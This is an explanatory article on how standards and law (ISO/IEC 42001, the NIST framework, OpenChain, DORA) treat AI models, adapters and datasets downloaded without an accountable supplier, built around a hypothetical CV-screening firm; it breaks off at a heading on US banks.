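# AI models, adapters and datasets with no accountable supplier: how standards and law treat them

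## What a supplier normally does, and what is missing without one

Most organisations that build an AI system start from a model that another organisation trained. They often add an adapter, a small file that fits the model to a particular job, and they train or test the result on data that somebody else collected. Much of this material is free to download from public websites. The companies and individuals who put it there mostly have no obligations to the people who use it. Some give no real name, and some have disappeared. Yet management standards and much regulation are written as if there were a supplier whom the user can question, bind by agreement and hold to account.

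A component is anything that an organisation, the integrator, takes from outside and builds into its AI system. The publisher is whoever makes the component available for download, whether or not they created it. A host is a platform that stores and distributes components from many publishers.

### Weights, adapters and datasets

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model behaves. Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, reports 8.2 billion weights in its Qwen3-8B, and the model's files total 16.4 gigabytes, or two bytes per weight. To download the files, a developer writes one line of code naming the publisher and the model, and a software library fetches them from the host. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) prints such a line for a smaller Qwen model. Usually nobody signs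 anything, and the publisher never learns what the developer uses the files for.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights frozen and stores a pair of small matrices, B and A, for each layer it alters. The adapted model then uses W + BA in place of the original weight matrix W, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of "rank" 16 stores one matrix of 4,096 by 16 and another of 16 by 4,096, about 131,000 numbers in all. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) gives the usual size of an adapter as around 1% of the model. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) describes their size in megabytes instead of gigabytes. Files this small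 are easy to make and share, and according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026), users have put hundreds of thousands of them on Hugging Face, the dominant host.

BA is a correction to one particular W, so an adapter attached to a different model either fails to load or alters the wrong weights. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) searched Hugging Face for adapters belonging to two families of base model and drew 40 at random from each set of results. Only 6 of the 80 passed its checks for the base model in question. Two thirds of those that loaded had a different base model and may well work perfectly on it. Many people would also search for an adapter by name.

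Datasets are collections of examples, such as texts, images or tables, used to train or test a model. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 500,000 public datasets and more than 2 million models on its platform in 2025. Developers with no affiliation accounted for 39% of downloads that year, up from 17% before 2022. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that developers declare the training data for only 7.1% of Hugging Face models, so the link from a model to its datasets is usually missing.

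A hypothetical firm in the European Union built software that screens job applications, and supplies it to employers under its own name. The software runs on an open 8-billion-parameter model, which a large and well-known company published under the Apache License 2.0. An adapter makes the model compare a CV with a job description and return a score. The adapter came from a pseudonymous account that has since been deleted, so the firm uses a copy it saved. The firm used a public dataset of CVs to tune the system further and to test it. The dataset's page does not clearly explain where the data came from, and nobody at the firm knows who collected the CVs or whether the people in them agreed.

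### Permission without a promise

The firm has a licence for the base model, at least. A licence is permission to do what copyright would otherwise forbid, though whether copyright covers weights at all is unsettled. In a supply contract, by contrast, the two sides exchange promises that either can enforce in court. Someone who redistributes Apache-licensed files must pass on the licence and certain notices, but the publisher takes on no duty in return to answer questions, fix faults or keep the files online. Under the standard notice in the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0*, the publisher offers the work on an "AS IS" basis, "WITHOUT WARRANTIES OR CONDITIONS OF ANY KIND". How well this disclaimer stands up in court depends on the applicable law. Section 9 of the licence allows anyone who redistributes the work to sell support, a warranty or an indemnity, on their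 own responsibility alone, so a firm can get a supplier for Apache-licensed weights if a redistributor offers these services.

Even the permission to reuse a model or dataset is often poorly documented. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 models and 1,015 datasets on Hugging Face whose labels named one of three permissive licences. Only 3.2% of the models and 2.3% of the datasets came with both the full licence text and a notice naming a copyright holder, compared with 74.2% of the applications that used them on the code-sharing site GitHub. Qwen's listing for Qwen3-8B shows a licence file dated about three months after the first upload. Jewitt and colleagues argue that without these documents the licence may not cover the reuse, leaving it under ordinary copyright, where only the owner may copy. This is more a risk than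 a settled rule. A publisher who chose the label "MIT" would be poorly placed to sue someone who relied on it, but that weakness would not affect a claim by the owner of material that the publisher had no right to license.

### The six things a contract supplies

Had the hiring firm bought its components under ordinary supply contracts, it would have received six things along with the files:

- identity: a named party with an address, whom a court can find;
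- information: answers about how the supplier made and tested the component and what it is unfit for, including answers to questions that come up only after the sale;
- warranty: a promise that the component meets a stated description or standard;
- repair: a duty to fix faults, usually within a set time;
- notice: word of faults, changes and withdrawals, without the customer having to go looking;
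- remedy: money or other redress when one of these promises fails.

The lawyer Kyle Mitchell, in *Open Source Unsolved Security*, describes warranties and indemnities as legally enforceable promises from developers to cover users financially when things go wrong. A seller might warrant, for example, that it will patch security holes within thirty days. Mitchell also describes how such promises can fail. A start-up signs every warranty its large customer wants, its code lets in ransomware, and it goes bankrupt before it pays, so careful buyers also ask for insurance. The standards and laws are written with an accountable counterparty in mind, meaning an identifiable party that owes the user duties concerning a component and that the user can force to perform them or pay.

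### Five ways to be without one

The hiring firm's base model has a known publisher who owes the firm nothing. Such publishers still often do much of a supplier's work. They write documentation, release corrected versions and sometimes answer questions in public, but they can stop at any time.

A pseudonymous publisher may be just as helpful while the account is active, but a firm cannot contract with a party it cannot identify. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) makes this point about the written agreements that EU law expects. No identifiable person or firm had taken responsibility for anything the adapter's page said about training data.

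A component is orphaned when its publisher has gone but it is still in use. The publisher's name may survive, since a dissolved company leaves an entry in a register, but the only information left is what somebody happened to save, and the publisher will issue no more fixes or warnings. The hiring firm's adapter was already pseudonymous and is now orphaned too.

Some publishers' terms forbid certain uses. Responsible AI Licences, for instance, rule out listed purposes such as surveillance. A publisher may also restrict some of its models more than others. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026) describes a smaller model that developers may use commercially and a much larger one with restrictions. An integrator who ignores a restriction may face a claim from the publisher and still has no claim against it.

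Users of leaked weights are in the worst position. Meta's first LLaMA model, meant for approved researchers, spread over file-sharing networks in March 2023. The maker of a leaked model may be well known, but it did not publish the model. The person who did had no right to license it, so any licence file that comes with the leak grants no rights.

In the table, "at will" means that the publisher may do the thing but need not. The last column is an addition to the six, included because the last two cases differ from the others mainly in lacking permission.

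| Case | Identity | Information | Warranty | Repair | Notice | Remedy | Permission to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known publisher who owes nothing | yes | at will | no | at will | at will | no | yes |
| Pseudonymous publisher | no | at will | no | at will | at will | no | as labelled |
| Publisher who has gone | sometimes | what survives | no | no | no | no | usually continues |
| Terms forbid the use | yes | at will | no | at will | at will | no | no |
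| Leaked weights | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Every entry in the warranty and remedy columns is "no". Users are more likely to get documentation and fixes from a well-known publisher, but they have no more of a contractual claim against it than against an unknown one.

### "I am not a supplier"

Open-source software developers had this argument before AI integrators did. In December 2021 a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library for the programming language Java, became public, and companies rushed to find out whether they were exposed. On 21 January 2022 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project behind curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, received an email addressed to "Haxx Team Partner". *LogJ4 Security Inquiry* (Stenberg, 2022) reproduces it. The sender wanted answers to eight questions within 24 hours, including which versions of Log4j he used,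 whether he had suffered any security incidents and on what dates he would finish the repairs. The email did not mention which product it concerned, and none of his code used Log4j. Stenberg replied that he would gladly answer once they had signed a support contract. The company wrote back to ask whether he meant that it was not a customer, which he did. He later named the company as the insurer MetLife.

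*I am not a supplier* (Thomas Depierre, 2022) argues that free software has no supply chain because the people who write it are not suppliers. Manufacturers have supply chains because they spent years building relationships with the firms that sell them parts. Software companies borrowed the phrase after a run of failures in free code, and began to expect the developers of that code to test it, release it and secure their accounts in certain ways. But those developers have no business relationship with the companies, receive nothing from them, and publish under licences that disclaim all responsibility. Depierre calls a company that uses his work "a raccoon digging through dumpsters for free code". He would happily become a supplier for a fair price and under a different licence.

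The argument is hard to fault as a description of contract. The further claim that nobody can apply rules to him goes too far, because a legislature can impose duties on people who never signed anything. Mitchell notes that some jurisdictions already require minimal warranties whatever the licence terms. Much of the essay's moral force also comes from volunteers who burn out doing unpaid work, and that doesn't apply to a company like Alibaba, even though its Apache-licensed weights carry the same disclaimer.

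David Wheeler of the Linux Foundation accepted the complaint but defended the term "supply chain". In *Distinguish between source and vendor*, Wheeler (2023) argues that the term has covered open-source software for too long to change now, and that the word causing the trouble is "supplier". He would call anyone who provides software a source, and keep "vendor" for a source who is paid and has a contractual relationship. A lake can be a water source in a water supply chain without being a water vendor. In his view, an organisation that wants vendor services from a mere source should do the work itself or pay somebody to do it. Appelquist (2023), in *When software isn't a "supply"*, preferred "software dependency chain" when talking to open-source developers. These positions differ little in substance from Depierre's.

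Mitchell objects more broadly to the term "open source supply chain", which he considers a slip of the tongue by companies that want a warranty, an indemnity or a support contract they have not bought. He argues that open source is a distribution system, like container shipping, and that a buyer whose new laptop has dead pixels does not file a claim against the shipping line. The comparison suits a host like Hugging Face rather well. Where buyers can negotiate for stronger promises, those who need more security pay more, and sellers who promise more can afford to deliver it. Open source removed this link between price and security by settling on licences that disclaim all liability.

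His solution works only where there is someone to pay. Stenberg's team sells commercial support for curl, and the hiring firm might find a company willing to take responsibility for its base model. But the firm has nobody to pay for the adapter and doesn't know whom to ask about the dataset. Weights are also harder for a stranger to vouch for than code. A competent programmer can read curl's source and repair it, but without a record of the training data, nobody can find out why the model gives lower scores to certain CVs by reading its 8 billion weights.

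### The accountability horizon

An organisation may lack information about the other party as well as the power to bind it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of what an organisation can see the accountability horizon, "the point beyond which an actor cannot 'see'". An organisation generally knows those it deals with directly, and perhaps those with whom they deal in turn, but it may know nothing about anyone further along the chain. The limit applies in both directions, so a company that makes a model knows little about where customers will use it, and the customers know little about how it was trained.

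Most schemes for governing AI rely on risk assessment, which needs both kinds of knowledge. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no actor has enough of both to assess the risks reliably, and they doubt that risk management is the right approach to such chains. *Position is Power* (2025) finds the same difficulty with the standing instructions that successive companies add to one language model, because each company sees only its own. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a risk may arise only from the interaction of parts that different companies made, so none of them could have reported it.

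Cobbe and colleagues were writing mainly about AI that customers rent over the internet from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Those customers have a contract at the first step, though a lopsided one. An integrator that downloads its components has the advantage of holding the files, so it can test them for as long as it likes and the provider can't change them overnight. But it is worse off if it can't see past the first step in its supply chain, which may be the case. The hiring firm can name the publisher of its base model, but no one further back. Outside maps help little. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) links some 9,700 actors using more than 13,000 public documents, largely news articles, press releases and company blogs. It maps organisations, so a lone account that uploads an adapter is unlikely to appear.

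The maker of that adapter, in turn, doesn't know that it now ranks job applicants, and could not warn the firm of a fault even if they found one and wanted to. Cobbe and colleagues suggest ways to help actors see further along the supply chain, including tracking the flow of data between them, legal duties to disclose arrangements, and having providers check who their customers are. They admit that the difficulties "are not easily overcome". Most of these measures also need someone at the next step in the chain who keeps records and will share them.

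## What AI management standards ask for when there is no supplier to question

A management-system standard sets rules for how an organisation runs part of its work. A certificate under such a standard covers the organisation's procedures, not any model it uses. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, formally ISO's *Information technology* (2023). Organisations adopt it voluntarily, though a large customer may insist on it. The 2023 text is still in use, and CEN, one of the European standards bodies, approved it unchanged as a European standard in March 2026. That adoption does not in itself show that a certified firm complies with the EU AI Act.

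### Risks, controls and evidence

An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 starts with a risk assessment. It identifies what could go wrong with an AI system, estimates the likelihood and the consequences for itself, individuals and society, and compares the result with limits it has set in advance. It then chooses measures, which the standard calls controls, to deal with the risks. It checks its choice against the 38 reference controls in Annex A to make sure it has missed nothing necessary, and writes a statement of applicability, which gives a reason for every control it includes or leaves out. A designated manager approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.

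ISO's two examples of a good reason for leaving out a control are that the risk assessment did not find it necessary and that no outside requirement calls for it. Other reasons are possible, but having no one to ask is a weak one, because difficulty in carrying out a control doesn't reduce the risk. For the hiring firm, whose adapter scores job applicants, the missing publisher increases the risk.

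An auditor then looks for evidence that the organisation does what its documents describe. ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) bars auditors from recommending specific solutions to the clients they certify. An auditor may tell the hiring firm that its handling of downloaded components could improve, but the firm has to design the improvement itself and then defend it.

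A firm with no supplier to question has a good deal of freedom in how it applies ISO/IEC 42001. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, describes the standard as light on detail and free of prescriptive requirements. The controls in Annex A use the word "shall", which makes them binding on an organisation that includes them. Annex B explains how to carry out each control. It consists mostly of "should" statements, which organisations ought to follow where possible, according to the University of Edinburgh's course slides, *Controls and implementation*. Most of the steps a firm cannot take without a supplier are in Annex B.

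### Does a free download have a supplier?

"Supplier" is not among the 26 terms that ISO/IEC 42001 itself defines. A firm might therefore argue, with Depierre, that a stranger who uploads a file is not a supplier, so a control on suppliers does not apply. The guidance gives this argument some support. AvISO's *Suppliers*, a British consultancy's page on control A.10.3, advises organisations to require a supplier to take corrective action when a component does not perform as intended, which is impossible if the uploader's account has been deleted. P-SSCRM's *Manage suppliers*, part of a separate framework for software supply chains, covers AI models by name, yet most of its supplier controls are contract terms or agreements to give notice, and the hiring firm could meet hardly any of them for its adapter.

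The same guidance on A.10.3 also supports the opposite reading. It lists datasets, models and software libraries among the things that suppliers provide, without mentioning payment or a contract, and many software libraries are free. ISO 9000:2015, the vocabulary for quality management, defines a supplier as an organisation that provides a product or service. ISO/IEC 42001 does not adopt that definition, but auditors who also work on quality management know it well. The certification body Schellman counts whoever designs and trains a model as part of the supply chain of the firm that offers a system built on it. It holds that the firm must ensure that the model maker's practices are trustworthy, which the firm cannot do for the adapter.

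The hiring firm would gain little by showing that the publisher is not a supplier. Clause 8.1 of the standard requires an organisation to control externally provided processes, products and services that are relevant to its AI management system, and it does not mention suppliers. The firm cannot leave the clause out, because it is in the main text and the statement of applicability only allows firms to leave out controls. An adapter from a deleted account is still an external product, so the firm has to control it whatever it calls the publisher, and the better reading is that the duty stays with the user. The guidance on dealing with the supplier no longer applies, however, and the firm needs something else in its place.

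### What an auditor can find under each control

*Third-Party Risk Management Under ISO 42001 and the EU AI Act*, by the certification body A-LIGN, lists five questions about evidence for clause 8.1 that an organisation must be able to answer. They ask whether it knows which suppliers influence the model's behaviour or the integrity of the training data, has defined requirements for those suppliers, can detect a material change, has contractual means to enforce notification and traceability, and can show that it monitors performance.

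The hiring firm can answer four of these questions about its adapter if it asks them about the file instead of the publisher. It knows which file affects the scores, can set requirements for that file, can use a digital fingerprint to detect any change to its saved copy, and can monitor the scores. It has to answer no only to the question about contracts. A-LIGN warns that a management system is incomplete if the answers are unclear, and that accountability does not pass to the third party. A clear "no", followed by what the firm does instead, seems consistent with both statements, although an auditor used to seeing contracts might need persuading.

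Control A.10.2 requires an organisation to allocate the responsibilities in an AI system's life cycle between itself, its partners, suppliers, customers and third parties. A publisher who is not a supplier is still a third party, so the control still applies. AvISO's *Allocating responsibilities* sets out the guidance, which is to document everyone involved, including those who provide data and models, and determine what each is responsible for. An auditor would expect a table of tasks and names, and for a purchased component would probably ask for the agreement in which the supplier accepted its share of the responsibilities.

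The firm can draw up the table without a supplier, but no supplier will have accepted the duties in it. If the firm writes that the adapter's publisher is responsible for the quality of the training data, the auditor can ask for evidence that the publisher agreed. An accurate table records that an unidentified person trained and uploaded the adapter and has no continuing duties. Every task that a supplier would normally do, such as watching for faults, then needs a named person at the firm, who may not have known the task was theirs.

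A.10.3, the control on suppliers, requires an organisation to have a process to ensure that its use of what suppliers provide fits its approach to responsible AI. This requirement concerns the organisation's own use, so all the evidence for it can come from inside: criteria for choosing components, a risk rating for each, a record of how each one fits into the system, and regular checks. Two pieces of guidance are harder to follow. The first is to require corrective action from the supplier. If the adapter starts giving strange scores, the firm can instead switch it off, retrain it or replace it, and an auditor can test whether the firm is ready to do so. The second is to make sure that "the supplier of an AI system" delivers documentation. This arguably does not apply to an adapter, which is only part of an AI system, but the firm will still need to write its own documentation, mostly from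 tests.

The data controls in A.7 do not depend on a supplier in the same way. Under A.7.3 an organisation must determine and document how it acquired and selected its data. Thamer James' *ISO 42001 acquisition of data* (2025), a consultant's page on this control, lists open-source data as a possible source alongside approved suppliers, partners and synthetic data. The hiring firm can record where it found the CV dataset, when it downloaded it, why it chose it, how many CVs it holds and which occupations they cover. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Data Considerations and How ISO 42001—and ISO 9001—Can Help* (2024) adds questions about earlier handling of the data, the people it describes, and rights such as copyright and privacy. The firm can often answer these only with "unknown", which is truthful but should lead it to revisit the risk assessment.

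A.7.4 is stricter. It requires the organisation to define data quality requirements and ensure that the data it uses to develop and operate the system meets them. An auditor would expect written requirements and measurements against them. The firm can measure missing fields, duplicates and the mix of occupations in the file, and it can have recruiters check a sample of the labels, but it cannot check whether the CVs are genuine or whether somebody removed all the unsuccessful applicants before publication. Because the firm writes the requirements itself, it could pass by leaving out everything it cannot check. To catch this, an auditor should compare the requirements with the risk assessment. If the risk assessment lists unfair scoring as a risk and the data requirements cover only missing fields, the firm needs to explain the gap.

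Read literally, A.7.4 might also cover the data used to develop the downloaded weights, which are now part of the system. No integrator could comply, because the base model's publisher has that model's data and nobody knows who has the adapter's. In practice, it makes more sense to apply A.7.4 to the data the firm itself handles and to treat the weights as an external product under clause 8.1. The firm should record this choice, or an auditor may take the gap for an oversight.

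Control A.7.5 only requires an organisation to define and document a process for recording the provenance of its data. According to AvISO's *Data provenance*, the record can include the creation, updating and validation of the data and transfers of control over it. The record for the CV dataset would start on the day of the download, with everything earlier marked as unknown, and the firm could still show a working process. Under the guidance, organisations should also consider whether they need to verify provenance, given the data's source, content and use. It is hard to see how a firm could decide against verification when it uses CVs of unknown origin in a system that affects people's chances of a job.

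### The NIST framework

The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers the same subject. Version 1.0 dates from January 2023, and nobody certifies organisations against it. The framework lists outcomes under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and largely avoids the word "supplier". The heading of GOVERN 6, for example, refers to risks "arising from third-party software and data". A free adapter is third-party software or something very like it, so applying GOVERN 6 to one doesn't require deciding who counts as a supplier.

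A NIST crosswalk lists the matching parts of ISO/IEC 42001 beside each outcome. It cites the guidance in Annex B, and the table below gives the control in Annex A with the same number. The last column shows what the hiring firm could produce without help from any publisher.

| NIST outcome | Subject | Matching parts of ISO/IEC 42001 | Evidence the hiring firm can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 6.1 | Policies on third-party risks, including infringement of rights | A.10.2, A.10.3 | A rule on who may download components and who checks their licences |
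| GOVERN 6.2 | Contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party data or AI systems | A.10.2, A.10.3 | A rehearsed plan for running without the adapter |
| MAP 4.1 | Mapping the legal risks of components, including third-party data and software | Clause 4.1, A.2.2, A.9.2, A.9.4 | Saved licence texts, and a list of rights that nobody has confirmed |
| MAP 4.2 | Internal risk controls for components | A.6.2.7, A.8.2, A.10.3 | Test results and limits on use |
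| MANAGE 3.1 | Regular monitoring of third-party resources | A.10.2, A.10.3 | Dated checks of the scores and of the host's pages |
| MANAGE 3.2 | Monitoring of pre-trained models during maintenance | A.4.4, A.6.2.6 | The same checks for the base model |

The firm can produce something for every row. GOVERN 6.2 may even be easier to meet without a supplier, because a firm with a support contract is tempted to treat the contract as its contingency plan.

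In the dispute over A.10.3, the crosswalk is also modest evidence for a broad reading. It matches GOVERN 6.1, GOVERN 6.2 and MANAGE 3.1, which cover third-party material in general, only to A.10.2 and A.10.3 in ISO/IEC 42001. A firm that left out both controls because it had no supplier would have no counterpart to these outcomes, which suggests that NIST understood the supplier controls broadly. But NIST has no authority to interpret an ISO standard, and it worked from the final draft.

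The crosswalk is also a poor checklist. MAP 4.1 mentions the legal risks of third-party data, but its matches do not include A.7.3, under which an organisation would record its rights in the data. The entry for pre-trained models lists A.4.4, on tooling, and A.6.2.6, on operation and monitoring, but none of the supplier controls. That is sensible for a downloaded base model, because the firm has the weights and must maintain them like any other tool.

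### Standards for material that nobody sold

Two standards from OpenChain, a Linux Foundation project on open-source compliance, start from the case where there is no supplier to question, which ISO/IEC 42001 addresses only in part. ISO/IEC 5230 (2020) covers licences, and ISO/IEC 18974 (2023) covers security. Both apply to the organisation that takes in open-source software and passes it on in its own products, and neither requires the people who wrote the code to do anything.

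ISO/IEC 5230 requires an organisation to have a written policy, trained staff, a bill of materials listing the open-source components in each product, and a procedure for meeting the terms of each licence. The organisation must also publish a way for outsiders to send it questions about open-source compliance, so customers can ask it about a component even if it has no supplier to ask. ISO/IEC 18974 adds a security routine in which the organisation checks every listed component for known vulnerabilities, rates them, decides what to do about them, and keeps checking after the product has shipped. Under either standard, an auditor examines the organisation's procedures and the records they produce, or the organisation can certify itself.

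Both standards are about software, and their definition of open source refers to software licences. From the text alone, it is doubtful that they extend to weights and datasets. TrustedOSS's *AI System Compliance and Open Source Management* advises organisations that already follow the two standards to apply the same principles when they develop AI systems. The OpenChain Project's *AI Compliance*, a guide from its Korean group, gives more detail. It divides an AI system into software libraries, pre-trained models and training datasets. Libraries go through the usual process, each model needs its own licence check because the terms vary so much, and datasets go on the component list with their licences.

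The guide contains some errors. It refers to clauses 8.5, 8.6 and 8.8 of ISO/IEC 42001, but clause 8 ends at 8.4. It also says a model is truly open source only if its training data and code are published as well as its weights, and advises firms to be ready to tell an auditor whether a model qualifies. It then lists Qwen 3 as qualifying, apparently because of its Apache licence, although Qwen has not released the training data. A firm that copied this entry into its records would be claiming to have information it lacks.

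The security routine carries over less well than the licence routine. ISO/IEC 18974 relies on people finding flaws in software and publishing them in shared databases. The hiring firm would not learn from such a database that its adapter marks down applicants with employment gaps. The firm can and should search for known flaws in the library that loads the adapter, but finding none would not show how the adapter scores people.

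The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) comes closest to the hiring firm's situation. It is voluntary, and the seventh of its thirteen principles covers the supply chain. Anyone who operates an AI system and chooses to use a poorly documented or poorly secured model or component must be able to justify the decision in writing, for example on the grounds that no other supplier had the component. The operator and the developer must then assess the component's risks and put mitigating controls in place, and the operator must share the documentation with end-users in an accessible form. Both must also run their own evaluations of any released model they intend to use. The eighth principle requires developers who use training data from public sources to document where they got it and how they used it, because somebody may have tampered with it.

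ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, adopted the code's principles, first in a technical specification in 2025 and then, around the turn of 2026, in a European standard, EN 304 223. Like the code, the standard is voluntary. Both ETSI documents concern security, so a firm could satisfy them in full and still have an unfair adapter. But their method would suit other risks equally well. It allows a firm to use an undocumented component, holds the firm responsible for that choice, and doesn't require a publisher to question.

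Guidance for auditors has begun to allow for this too. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers audits of organisations that develop or fine-tune models, which the hiring firm does on a small scale. Auditors should review the licences of training datasets as well as contracts with data providers, so a dataset without a contract isn't automatically a failure. They should also check that the organisation manages its open-source components or has "compensating controls", and that it has signed, versioned and validated its weights before use. The hiring firm can take all of these steps with a file from a deleted account.

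### An entry for the hiring firm

A careless firm would write in its statement of applicability: "A.10.3, not applicable. All AI components are open source and we have no suppliers." An auditor should reject this because it includes no finding from the risk assessment, and because clause 8.1 would apply anyway. An auditor could accept the entry below for the adapter. The firm and the details in the entry are invented.

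| Part of the entry | What the firm writes |
|---|---|
| Control and decision | A.10.3, included. We apply it to every external component, whether or not we have a contract for it. |
| Reason | The risk assessment rates the adapter as high risk, because it directly affects applicants' scores. |
| Component | CV-scoring adapter, saved copy of 3 February, with the file's fingerprint, the exact base model it fits and a saved copy of its download page. |
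| Publisher | A pseudonymous account, since deleted. We wrote to the host on 10 June and could not reach the account holder. We have no contract, no warranty and no source of fixes. |
| Justification for use | In our trials the base model alone ranked applicants less consistently. We found no documented adapter for this task. We plan to train our own by 31 March. |
| Requirements | The adapter must load on the named base model and pass our accuracy and fairness tests. We do not rely on the publisher's description of the training data. |
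| In place of supplier notices | The lead engineer compares the month's scores with the test results and checks for reported flaws in the base model and the loading software. |
| In place of supplier repairs | The lead engineer can disable the adapter within one working day. Recruiters then read the CVs themselves. We last rehearsed this on 2 September. |
| Remaining risk | Unknown training data may have caused unfair scoring that our tests do not detect. The managing director accepts this risk until 31 March. |
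| Records | Risk assessment, test report, monthly checks, rehearsal notes, signed acceptance. |

Each line of the entry gives the auditor something to check. They can compare the fingerprint with the file in use, read the monthly checks, and ask the lead engineer to switch the adapter off. If the engineer doesn't know how, the firm has a nonconformity, however well the entry is written. The tests also have to be good enough for the entry to rely on them.

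The justification is the line most open to challenge. An adapter is fairly cheap to train, so an auditor may well ask why the firm didn't make its own. The base model is easier to defend, since few firms could afford to train one. The firm's best answer about the adapter is that it has no good data to train on. The only CVs it holds in any number come from the public dataset, whose origin it also cannot explain. The planned replacement would give the adapter a known maker but would not explain where the data came from.

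The firm could write a similar entry for that dataset under A.7.5, with a provenance record that begins at the download and a list of what it tried to find out. An auditor might accept this as evidence of a working process. But the firm could keep its certificate and still be breaking data protection law, because the managing director can accept a risk to the firm but cannot consent on behalf of the people whose CVs are in the file.

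## Banking and government purchasing rules built around contracts

Financial regulators and government buyers rely heavily on contracts to control the risks of outside technology. The regulator tells the bank or agency which promises to obtain, and the supplier must make them to win the business. If the bank or agency downloads a component that has no accountable supplier, it has nobody to obtain those promises from.

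### What EU law requires in a bank's technology contracts

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), is an EU law meant to keep banks, insurers and other financial firms running when their technology fails or is attacked. It has applied since January 2025. Articles 28 to 30 cover providers of information and communication technology (ICT) services to these firms. Before signing a contract, a bank must investigate the provider and consider how hard that provider would be to replace. The bank must also keep a register of all such contracts, which its supervisor can demand to see.

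Under Article 30, every contract must describe the services, say where the provider will process data, set service levels and give the bank termination rights. The provider must help when an incident occurs, free or at a price agreed in advance, and must cooperate with supervisors. Stricter terms apply if the service supports a "critical or important function", such as one whose disruption would materially impair the bank's finances or services. The provider must then accept precise performance targets, report developments that could affect the service, test its contingency plans and allow inspections and audits. It must also keep providing the service for a transition period while the bank moves elsewhere. Article 30 leaves the bank and the provider to negotiate compensation.

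Suppose a bank rents the hiring firm's CV-screening software as an online service. The firm is then a provider and has to accept the terms. DORA also has rules on subcontractors, but they don't cover the adapter's publisher, because the publisher provides no service to the firm. The firm would be making promises to the bank about a system that includes the adapter, without having received any promises about the adapter itself.

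### Is there a provider behind a download?

Another bank downloads an open language model and an adapter and runs them on its own servers to help assess loan applications. DORA's Articles 28 to 30 apply only if the bank uses an ICT service, which DORA defines as digital and data services provided through ICT systems "on an ongoing basis". Once the files are downloaded, the publisher runs nothing for the bank. The provider must also be an "undertaking", which in EU law generally means someone engaged in economic activity. A hobbyist who shares an adapter probably isn't one.

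The authorities have not settled whether free model weights count as an ICT service under DORA. In April 2024 the European Banking Authority received a question about whether software licensed for use on a financial firm's own premises is an ICT service, and whether a licence is "ongoing". It rejected the question because an answer to a similar one was forthcoming. According to Katten's *European Commission Clarifies Definition of ICT Services Under DORA*, that answer confirms that the definition is intentionally broad and leaves each financial firm to assess the services it relies on. A cautious bank might conclude that free weights are included.

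The better reading of DORA is that a downloaded file, on its own, falls outside Articles 28 to 30. If those articles applied, a bank using an adapter from a deleted account would need a written contract that it could never get, so the law would in effect ban the adapter. Nothing else in DORA points to such a ban. Article 25 lists "open source analyses" among the tests that financial firms should carry out. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which sets detailed risk management rules, requires them to keep track of open-source libraries and, where feasible, to test code from open-source projects before using it. Lawmakers evidently expected banks to run some software obtained without a service contract.

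If the bank's system fetches the weights from their host, Hugging Face, every time it starts, the bank relies on a continuing digital service from an identifiable company, which looks much more like an ICT service. Keeping its own copy would avoid that question and protect the bank if the publisher deleted the files.

### The duties that stay with the bank

A bank using a model that has no provider still has its own duties under DORA, which cover every ICT asset, meaning any software or hardware in its systems. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, treats the model itself as a software asset in its non-binding guide to the ICT risks of AI, *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025). BaFin also calls for particular attention to open-source components in AI that firms develop themselves, according to Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management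 and the Use of AI* (2026).

The bank must therefore list the base model and the adapter in its inventory, record how they depend on each other, and test and approve any change to them. If the model and adapter support a critical or important function, the bank must test the system at least once a year and scan it for known vulnerabilities every week. The bank's management body is ultimately responsible. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, a bank that accepts a remaining risk must record its justification and review it at least yearly. The hiring firm wrote a similar justification for its ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, but under a standard it had chosen to follow rather than a legal requirement like the bank's.

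Some of these rules are hard to apply to model weights. A source code review can cover the program that loads the weights, but not the weights themselves. Banks must also record the date support for an asset ends, where applicable, but the adapter has no such date because it never had support.

DORA's definition of a "legacy ICT system" includes systems still in use that their supplier no longer supports. All but the smallest financial firms must assess the risks of their legacy systems at least once a year. The definition seems to be written for ageing commercial products, but a bank could reasonably treat a system built on an orphaned adapter as a legacy system, since nobody else will fix it.

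These duties mainly concern security and continuity. BaFin expressly leaves aside the model's mathematical method, its data, and how the developer built and validated it. An adapter that marks down loan applicants from certain districts could run without interruption on a secure server and cause no problem under DORA. A supervisor might also miss a dependency that many banks share. If fifty banks download the same base model, none has a contract to enter in its register, so the registers will not show that all fifty depend on one publisher's work.

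### US banks and models that nobody will explain

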